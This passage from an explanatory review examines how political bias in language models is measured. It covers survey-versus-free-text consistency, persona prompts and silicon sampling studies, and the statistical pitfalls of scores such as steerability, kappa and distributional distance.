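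OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies to real users show signs of political bias. That figure covers all replies, including those unrelated to politics. If one reply in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI defined political bias, built the test and graded its own products.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposing sides, such as essays defending Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. A grading model checks whether both requests get equally thorough help. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Refusal rates were 3% for Sonnet, 5% for Opus and 9% for Llama 4.

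Only some of the models had a system prompt, a set of standing instructions added before a conversation. Claude's included an instruction to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, so small gaps between models mean little. The choice of grader seems to matter less. As graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise.

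Neither company's test can confirm or refute a survey result. A model that writes an excellent essay for whichever side the user requests would score very well on Anthropic's measure, but it could still favor one side when the user requests neither. Both tests also count an unjustified refusal as a fault.

### Do survey answers predict free text?

The most direct evidence comes from studies that ask the same model the same question in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Moore and colleagues compared models' multiple-choice answers with the stances of their open-ended arguments and found large models reasonably consistent. Consistency was again lower on controversial topics, which are the ones that matter for political claims. As with paraphrases, Moore and colleagues may have found more consistency than Röttger and colleagues because they tested larger models on simpler questions.

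*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including the recent Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on issues such as immigration, climate policy and gun control. Each model rated statements on a five-point scale and also responded in its own words, using up to 50. For the seven open models, scores from the two formats had a correlation of 0.58, and 70.6% of the matched answers fell on the same side of the scale.

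That is a moderate connection. The three models that judged the free text put the same answer in the same category only 70% to 78% of the time, so some of the mismatch is probably scoring error. But all the matched questions used politically slanted language, which could push both kinds of answer the same way and make them agree more than they would on neutral questions.

Loaded terms also affected answers differently in the two formats. When a pair of questions differed only in a term, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants", the open models switched sides in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of free-text pairs. GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of its multiple-choice pairs, so the problem has not disappeared with newer models. But when the question contained a slanted assumption, such as that immigration lowers wages, eight of the ten models shifted more in free text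 than in multiple choice.

*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) used politicians' posts on X instead of survey questions. Models answered five versions of a multiple-choice question about whether they supported or opposed each post, with "neutral" and "not sure" also allowed. The models then wrote a reply to the politician and a comment for a repost. In the detailed comparison, Gemma 3 12B gave consistent multiple-choice answers for 1,460 of 2,000 posts. Even for these posts, the multiple-choice stance matched the reply only 59.8% of the time and the repost comment 55.4% of the time. All three matched for 48.9% of them.

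Many of those mismatches are mild. The researchers examined 30 of them by hand, checking 90 answers, and found 22 that took a weak or qualified stance. A model that chose "neutral" from the list and then wrote a mildly supportive reply would count as inconsistent. The model that labeled the written answers also made mistakes. In a separate check, it labeled 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments correctly.

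A model's answers to a questionnaire may also not predict its answers to another set of multiple-choice questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire, which Swiss voters use to compare candidates, and then had leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. The questionnaire answers were closest to left-wing parties. On the referendums, most models' votes were closest to centrist parties, and how far left a model had scored on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted (correlation −0.25).

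With only eight models in that comparison, even a fairly strong relationship could have gone undetected. Memorized referendum results are another possible explanation. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side on 47 of the 48 referendums, most of which were probably decided before its training ended. Because centrist parties often win Swiss referendums, a model that had learned the results would look centrist. Both parts of the study also used forced choices, so it provides no evidence about free text. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) similarly criticizes research on personality and values because many supposed tests of behavior still look like questionnaires.

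The evidence so far suggests that a model's forced-choice survey answers predict the general direction of its politics fairly well, but not its stance on a single question when it can answer freely. In the studies that compared the two formats question by question, the stances disagreed in roughly 30% to 45% of cases. Survey answers are even less reliable for predicting whether the model will take a side at all.

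### Local claims

Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models the way people are likely to use them, checking that the results hold when the prompt changes, and making only "local" claims, which are limited to the setting tested. For example, a researcher might claim that a model writes favorably about carbon taxes when users ask for blog posts, rather than that the model is left-wing.

The advice is sound, and it applies to open-ended tests too. Tam found that Llama 3.1 8B wrote neutrally after all 84 sentence openings. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues asked the same model for essays, blogs and speeches, and its texts leaned one way on 100 of 212 issues. At least 75 of those 100 issues were not about crime or hateful ideologies. Neither result is wrong, but a researcher who saw only one and described it as the model's behavior in "free text" would mislead readers.

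Claims about a single setting are less useful to someone who has to choose one model for many purposes, and nobody can test every use. Results from different settings can justify a broader claim if they agree. The claim that the larger tuned models of 2022 to 2024 lean liberal has this support, because the lean appeared in both forced answers and unforced writing. Claims that a particular model supports a particular policy usually lack it.

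A survey score can support a claim about how a model answers surveys, which may be all that is needed when, for instance, a company plans to use the model to fill in questionnaires. Researchers who want to make broader claims can start by giving the model a hundred of the same questions without answer options or any instruction to take a side, then reporting how often it takes one and how often that side matches its survey answer.

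## What happens when the prompt asks for someone else's answer

A persona prompt changes the model's task from giving its default answer to predicting how someone else would answer, such as a Democrat, a Russian, or a 45-year-old Catholic with a college degree. Researchers can check these predictions against polls. For example, if a model predicts that nearly all Republicans want stricter gun laws, a poll would show that it is wrong.

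If a persona describes a group, the model's probabilities should match the distribution of the group's answers. The best prediction is usually a single option when the persona describes one respondent. Researchers who simulate many respondents this way call the result a silicon sample.

Some prompts, such as "Pretend you are a Democrat", name a group but address the model as one member of it, so it is unclear whether they call for the group's answer or one member's.

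### OpinionQA's three kinds of persona

Santurkar and colleagues tried three ways of telling a model whom to imitate:

- **A prior survey answer (QA):** the prompt begins with a multiple-choice question in Pew's wording, for example about party, and the group's answer to it.
- **A short biography (BIO):** the prompt begins with a request for biographical information and a reply in free text that mentions the party.
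- **An instruction (PORTRAY):** the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a Democrat.

A base model can continue the text of the survey answer or the biography, but the instruction works only if the model tends to follow instructions.

To measure steerability, the researchers scored all three prompts on each question and kept the best result:

**steerability = the average, over all questions, of the highest alignment that any of the three prompts achieved**

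Alignment here is OpinionQA's usual score, calculated against the group named in the prompt. The table uses invented scores for two questions to show the effect of keeping the best result.

| | Prior answer | Biography | Instruction | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Question 2 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.775 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.825 |

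The steerability score is 0.825, although no single prompt averages more than 0.775, because the score uses the best of three prompts for each question. Choosing the best prompt requires knowing the group's real answers, so anyone simulating a new poll would have to settle on one prompt in advance. The formula also favors steering over the default, because steering gets three attempts per question and the default gets one. Even if personas changed the answers at random, the best of three attempts would often beat the default.

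Despite this advantage, steering helped only modestly. The researchers steered the nine models toward 22 groups, such as Republicans, Asian Americans and Jewish people, on their subset of 500 divisive questions. Every model except ada matched the groups better. But the improvement was usually about the same for every group, so a model that had represented some groups better than others still did. Text-davinci-002 had the smallest remaining gaps between groups.

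These models are old, but uneven accuracy is a problem for any silicon sample. If a model predicts liberals' answers better than conservatives', the difference between its simulated liberals and conservatives partly reflects its errors.

### Asking for a country's answer

Before each GlobalOpinionQA question, Durmus and colleagues asked their Anthropic model how someone from a particular country would respond. They did this for six countries, including China and Russia. On average, the model's answers became most similar to those of the country in the prompt.

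The model's answers to individual questions could still be badly wrong. On a question about sex between unmarried adults, asking how someone from Russia would answer raised the model's figure for "Morally unacceptable" from 0.8% to 73.9%, but only about 31% of Russians chose that answer. The model put 0.5% on "Morally acceptable", which 42.1% of Russians chose.

The model's answer was concentrated on the wrong option, since "Morally acceptable" was the most common answer among Russians. A concentrated answer could be defended because the prompt asks about "someone" rather than the whole population, but only if it favored the most common answer. The model's written explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality, which suggests that it relied on a stereotype.

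The researchers also had the model translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers on the team checked the translations. These prompts did not name a country. Changing the language did not make the answers most similar to those of people who speak that language. When asked in Russian, for example, the model still gave answers closer to the opinions of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians.

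Country and language prompts could produce opposite answers. One question was whether people should be able to call publicly for violent protests. When asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, the model replied that the government should be able to prevent such statements, the answer 57% of Turks gave. When asked in Turkish, it replied that people should be able to make them. A translated question is still a request for a default answer, so a researcher who wants a national group's answers has to name the group.

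Naming the country in the prompt can also account for most of the match between a silicon sample's averages and real ones. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a study of the European Social Survey in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), which also uses that survey, concludes that the match comes mainly from the label, not the individual profiles. It recommends using simulated samples only for exploratory rankings of countries, on topics that models are known to predict well and that no comparable survey covers.

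A correlation measures whether countries with high real averages also have high simulated ones. If a model overstated support for a policy by 20 points in every country, the correlation would be perfect even though every estimate was wrong.

### Are models closer to a country than other countries are?

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) told five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to answer as people from each of 15 countries, and compared the results with answers from people in other countries. They used 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with four-point scales, treated each set of answers as a point in space, and measured the distances between points.

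With an instruction adapted from earlier research, the average distance between models' answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the average distance between the answers of people in different countries. The researchers then used software to optimize a prompt containing example questions and answers, with half of the questions as training data, and the ratio fell to 1.94. Even then, a country's opinions were on average closer to those of another country than to the answers of a model told to answer for that country.

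The exact ratios are hard to interpret. GlobalOpinionQA records only national distributions, so a country's position presumably consists of averages, while the models had to choose one point on each scale. Suppose two countries average 0.45 and 0.55 on a question scored from 0 to 1, which puts them 0.10 apart. A model that can only answer 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1 can't get closer than about 0.12 to either country, so even its best available answer would be farther from the target country than the other country is. The large drop from 6.14 to 1.94 is more informative, since it shows that a result about "steerability" can depend heavily on how much effort went into the prompt.

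Khan and colleagues also tested whether success on some topics predicts success on others. They had the models answer a 24-question survey as people from 65 countries, and grouped the countries by six cultural dimensions, such as individualism. For both the models and real people, groupings based on only one or two dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance. So if a model can imitate Nigerians on family life, that is only weak evidence that it can imitate them on politics.

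Assigning a model a role can change its judgments even when the role should make no difference. When the models rated pairs of cover letters written in contrasting cultural styles, telling them that they were a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach significantly changed the ratings on three of the six dimensions. A persona can therefore shift a simulated respondent's answers for reasons unrelated to what people in that role think.

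### How far personas move a model's politics

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, gave seven open models 200,000 invented personas and had them take the Political Compass Test as each one. Most of the persona descriptions are about work or interests. One describes a Sri Lankan athletics coach, and another describes a French filmmaker who wants to make documentaries about cultural diplomacy.

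When given personas, larger models gave answers that covered more of the political map. The four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters covered between 14% and 35% of it, and the three with at least 70 billion covered between 37% and 49%. But in every model, the answers for most personas fell in the left-libertarian quadrant, where these models' default answers also tend to fall. If a researcher leaves politics out of a persona, the answers may therefore reflect the model's default politics.

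The researchers then added a political label to every persona. The label "right-authoritarian" moved all seven models in the intended direction, and it moved the large models by about 5 points on the economic scale and 7 on the social one. Both scales run from −10 to 10. The label "left-libertarian" moved the large models by only 1 to 2 points on each scale. Part of this difference is expected because the models started on the left-libertarian side and had less room to move that way.

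Three of the four small models moved to the economic *right* when the label was "left-libertarian", which lack of room can't explain. Qwen2.5-7B moved 2.83 points to the right, further than the 1.59 points it moved under the "right-authoritarian" label. One possible reason is that Americans often use "libertarian" for supporters of free markets, and a small model may react to the word without combining it with "left".

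Bernardelle and colleagues did not compare any of these answers with people's, and their personas don't represent a real population. The study shows that personas can produce a wide range of political positions. That range is necessary for simulating survey respondents but far from sufficient, because the positions also have to belong to the right people in the right proportions.

### Does a detailed persona help predict individuals?

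Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested persona prompts with 31 World Values Survey questions and more than 2,300 American respondents. Each persona listed up to eight facts about a real respondent: gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. They compared each prediction with the respondent's actual answer, then repeated the test using the same prompt without the persona.

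Llama-2-13B predicted 37.0% of the answers correctly without personas and 36.6% with them. Qwen3-4B predicted 39.1% correctly without personas and 39.8% with them. Random guessing would have been correct 27.3% of the time.

Without a persona, the prompt for a question is the same for every respondent, so at the low temperature the researchers used, the model will mostly repeat one answer. A repeated answer was therefore about as accurate as thousands of personalized predictions, which means the eight facts barely helped these models. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, and a fairer one would predict the public's most common answer for everybody.

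The personas did change how accurate the models were for particular groups. Llama's accuracy rose from 34.7% to 36.6% for people with low incomes and fell from 37.9% to 36.7% for those with medium incomes. The largest changes tended to occur in very small groups, where chance has more effect. Both models are small, and Llama-2-13B dates from 2023, so stronger models may make better use of a persona. But testing the models without personas takes little extra work, and any study that uses personas could report those results too.

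### How individual agreement can rise while the distribution gets worse

A researcher can judge simulated respondents by how often they match the individuals they represent, or by how closely their overall percentages match the public's. Improving one measure does not necessarily improve the other. Suppose ten people answer a poll, six supporting a policy and four opposing it, and a model predicts each person's answer under two prompts.

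| | Supporters predicted correctly | Opponents predicted correctly | Correct in total | Predicted support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Prompt 2 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 7 of 10 | 90% |

Prompt 1 makes four mistakes, but they cancel out because two turn supporters into opponents and two turn opponents into supporters. Its predicted support of 60% is therefore exactly right. Prompt 2 makes only three mistakes, but all three turn opponents into supporters, so it overstates support by 30 points. Prompt 2 is better for guessing what a particular person thinks but much worse for estimating public opinion.

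In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) looked for this conflict in three recent models: GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models predicted how 340 people who took the 2022 General Social Survey had answered two questions. For the first, respondents used a five-point scale to rate how far they agreed that vaccines are safe. For the second, they chose from three options, from "a great deal" to "hardly any", to say how much confidence they had in the federal government to ensure the safety of COVID-19 vaccines.

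Each prompt gave the person's sex, age, education, income, religion and party identification. There were six versions, which varied in style and in whether party came first, in the middle or last. The casual style used sentences that addressed the model as the respondent, while the formal style listed the same facts like a survey record. The researchers ran each prompt several times per person and kept the most frequent answer.

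They measured individual agreement with weighted kappa:

**κ = 1 − (mean squared error ÷ the error expected if predictions and answers were unrelated)**

Kappa is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the answers. In the invented poll, it is 0.17 for Prompt 1 and 0.29 for Prompt 2. For the overall percentages, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance but, unlike OpinionQA, did not divide it by the length of the scale.

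The baseline was an ordered logit, a standard regression that estimates how likely a person is to choose each option on an ordered scale. It used the same six facts and predicted answers only for people whose answers had not been used to fit it.

### Results for the vaccine questions

With the casual prompt and party last, the models' kappa ranged from 0.14 to 0.43. The regression reached 0.34 for vaccine safety and 0.48 for federal oversight, and clearly beat the models in four of the six combinations of model and question. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the regression was fitted to about 300 other people's answers to the same question and the models were given none. But it shows that the six facts contained more information than the models used.

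The models' predictions of people's opinions on vaccine safety were wrong in different directions. In the survey, 70% agreed that vaccines are safe, 26% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 4% disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that all 340 people would agree, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree. All three models were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. Claude's average error was 1.62 steps on the scale for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats.

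The models also rarely predicted the neutral answer. GPT-5.4-mini predicted it for nobody and Claude for 5% of people. Huang and Lee point out that a model that infers an opinion from every profile will miss the people who choose the neutral answer because they have no opinion. They cite a 2026 Pew report in which 16% of human answers were "not sure" when that option was available, compared with 4% of synthetic answers.

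The table shows how changes to the prompt affected the predictions about federal oversight. Positive changes in kappa and negative changes in distance are improvements.

| Change to the prompt | Measure | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party moved from last to first | Kappa | +0.161 | +0.122 | +0.017 |
| | Distance | −0.085 | −0.088 | −0.018 |
| Formal style, party still last | Kappa | +0.057 | +0.078 | +0.04 |
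| | Distance | −0.074 | +0.038 | −0.088 |
| Formal style and party first | Kappa | +0.180 | +0.134 | +0.073 |
| | Distance | −0.129 | −0.009 | −0.065 |

Putting party first in a formal prompt raised kappa in all three models. The gains for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, while Gemini's narrowly missed significance. The change also brought GPT-5.4-mini's percentages clearly closer to the real ones but barely changed Claude's.

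The formal style raised Claude's kappa but made its distribution score worse. This conflict was small but fairly robust. It remained when the researchers averaged over the three positions of party, and it also appeared with two other formal wordings when party came last. The other two models did not show it.

Kappa can rise even when errors don't shrink, because the denominator in its formula, the expected error, grows when predictions are more spread out. If the mean squared error stays at 0.60 and the expected error rises from 0.80 to 1.00, kappa goes from 0.25 to 0.40. In the study's main comparisons, kappa rose 23 times out of 24, but in 8 of those 23 the squared error rose too. One of the eight was Gemini's gain from the combined change. Reporting the average error next to kappa would reveal such cases.

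A follow-up experiment tested the list of facts and the formal wording separately, and most of the gain in agreement came from the list. For Claude, the list also improved the distribution on federal oversight by 0.090, while the formal wording worsened it by 0.137. Listing party as a separate item and moving it to the front may both help because they make party more prominent. Party was informative on this question, since 70% of the Democrats in the sample had a great deal of confidence in federal oversight, against 18% of the Republicans.

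Very small changes could shift the percentages without detectably affecting kappa. When the researchers gave income as a bracket instead of a single figure, GPT-5.4-mini's distribution for vaccine safety moved 0.118 further from the real one, and Claude's moved 0.132 closer. Repeating the original prompts a month or two later also changed some distributions.

The study covers only two questions on one subject. Its 340 respondents are not a representative sample, because only 38% of those eligible had taken the follow-up survey that contained the questions. The researchers also chose their comparisons after looking at the results. They still give sound practical advice that anyone who uses simulated respondents should test the prompt on a pilot sample of real people, check individual agreement and percentages separately, and use different answers to choose the prompt and to evaluate it.

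### Simulated people are too alike

GPT-5.4-mini's predictions had only about a quarter of the variance of the real answers. Other studies have also found that simulated answers vary too little. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares simulated respondents with World Values Survey answers from Singapore and finds that the simulated answers vary less on every question. On average, their standard deviation was about 24% of that of the real answers. The simulated answers varied most on homosexuality, where the figure was about 70%, perhaps because the models had learned that Singaporeans disagree about it.

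The problem can be more obvious when a question lets people tick several options. According to *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), there may be options that no simulated respondent picks.

More detailed personas improve individual predictions but don't necessarily restore the variety of people's answers. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) cites a project that built digital "twins" of real people from extensive information about them. The twins' accuracy was 87.7% of the human ceiling, but their answers varied markedly less than people's. The paper also cites evidence that matching the distribution of answers better made individual predictions less accurate.

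This lack of variety may do little harm to a ranking of product ideas by average appeal. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a method that reproduced people's rankings in 57 surveys about personal-care products at about 90% of the reliability that people achieve when asked twice. But respondents who are too alike would badly mislead a researcher who wants to know how divided the public is or how many people hold a minority view.

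### Answers that belong together

OpinionQA's score also doesn't measure how people combine their opinions. Suppose half the public supports one policy, and the same half supports another. A simulated sample could match the 50% support for each policy but have only 25% of its members supporting both, instead of 50%.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* measures how well models reproduce these links. It uses 193 World Values Survey questions and ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East. The method has three steps:

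1. For each question with ordinal options, calculate every group's average answer.
2. For each pair of questions, calculate whether groups that score high on one also score high on the other. This gives a table of correlations for people and another for the model.
3. Correlate the two tables with each other. A result of 1 means that the model links the same questions as people do, and 0 means that its links are unrelated to theirs.

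The study compares two ways of steering Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. One is an ordinary persona prompt. The other is OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model that developers trained on Reddit posts from forums for each group, such as one where people ask Germans questions.

| | Persona prompts | Training on each group's posts | Two halves of the real survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between questions | 0.158 | 0.090 | 0.999 |
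| Links between topics | 0.240 | −0.018 | 0.997 |

Training came closer than persona prompts to the real percentages for eight of the ten groups. Persona prompts reproduced the links between opinions slightly better, but made the answers less varied than they were with no persona. Neither method came close to the real survey. A researcher who compared only the percentages would have chosen the trained models and missed this failure.

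The links in this test are between group averages, and the ten groups overlap, since every respondent is also a man or a woman. The model answered each question separately, so the test could not show whether one simulated person holds a believable set of opinions. Phi-3-mini is also far weaker than current models, so the low figures may not apply to them. But the problem can also arise with larger models and more detailed personas. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) describes a project that based simulated people on interviews with real Americans. The project's researchers warn that these simulated people can predict a person's answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes are related across the sample.

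Better information about the people being simulated seems to improve accuracy. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* builds personas from public records of people's behavior instead of from a few demographic labels. Predictions for a group improved substantially when the personas were accurately assigned to it, and personas based on survey data worked better on new questions when they drew on more of the earlier answers. Simulated respondents are therefore most promising as a supplement to an existing survey, for example to fill in answers to questions that some respondents weren't asked.
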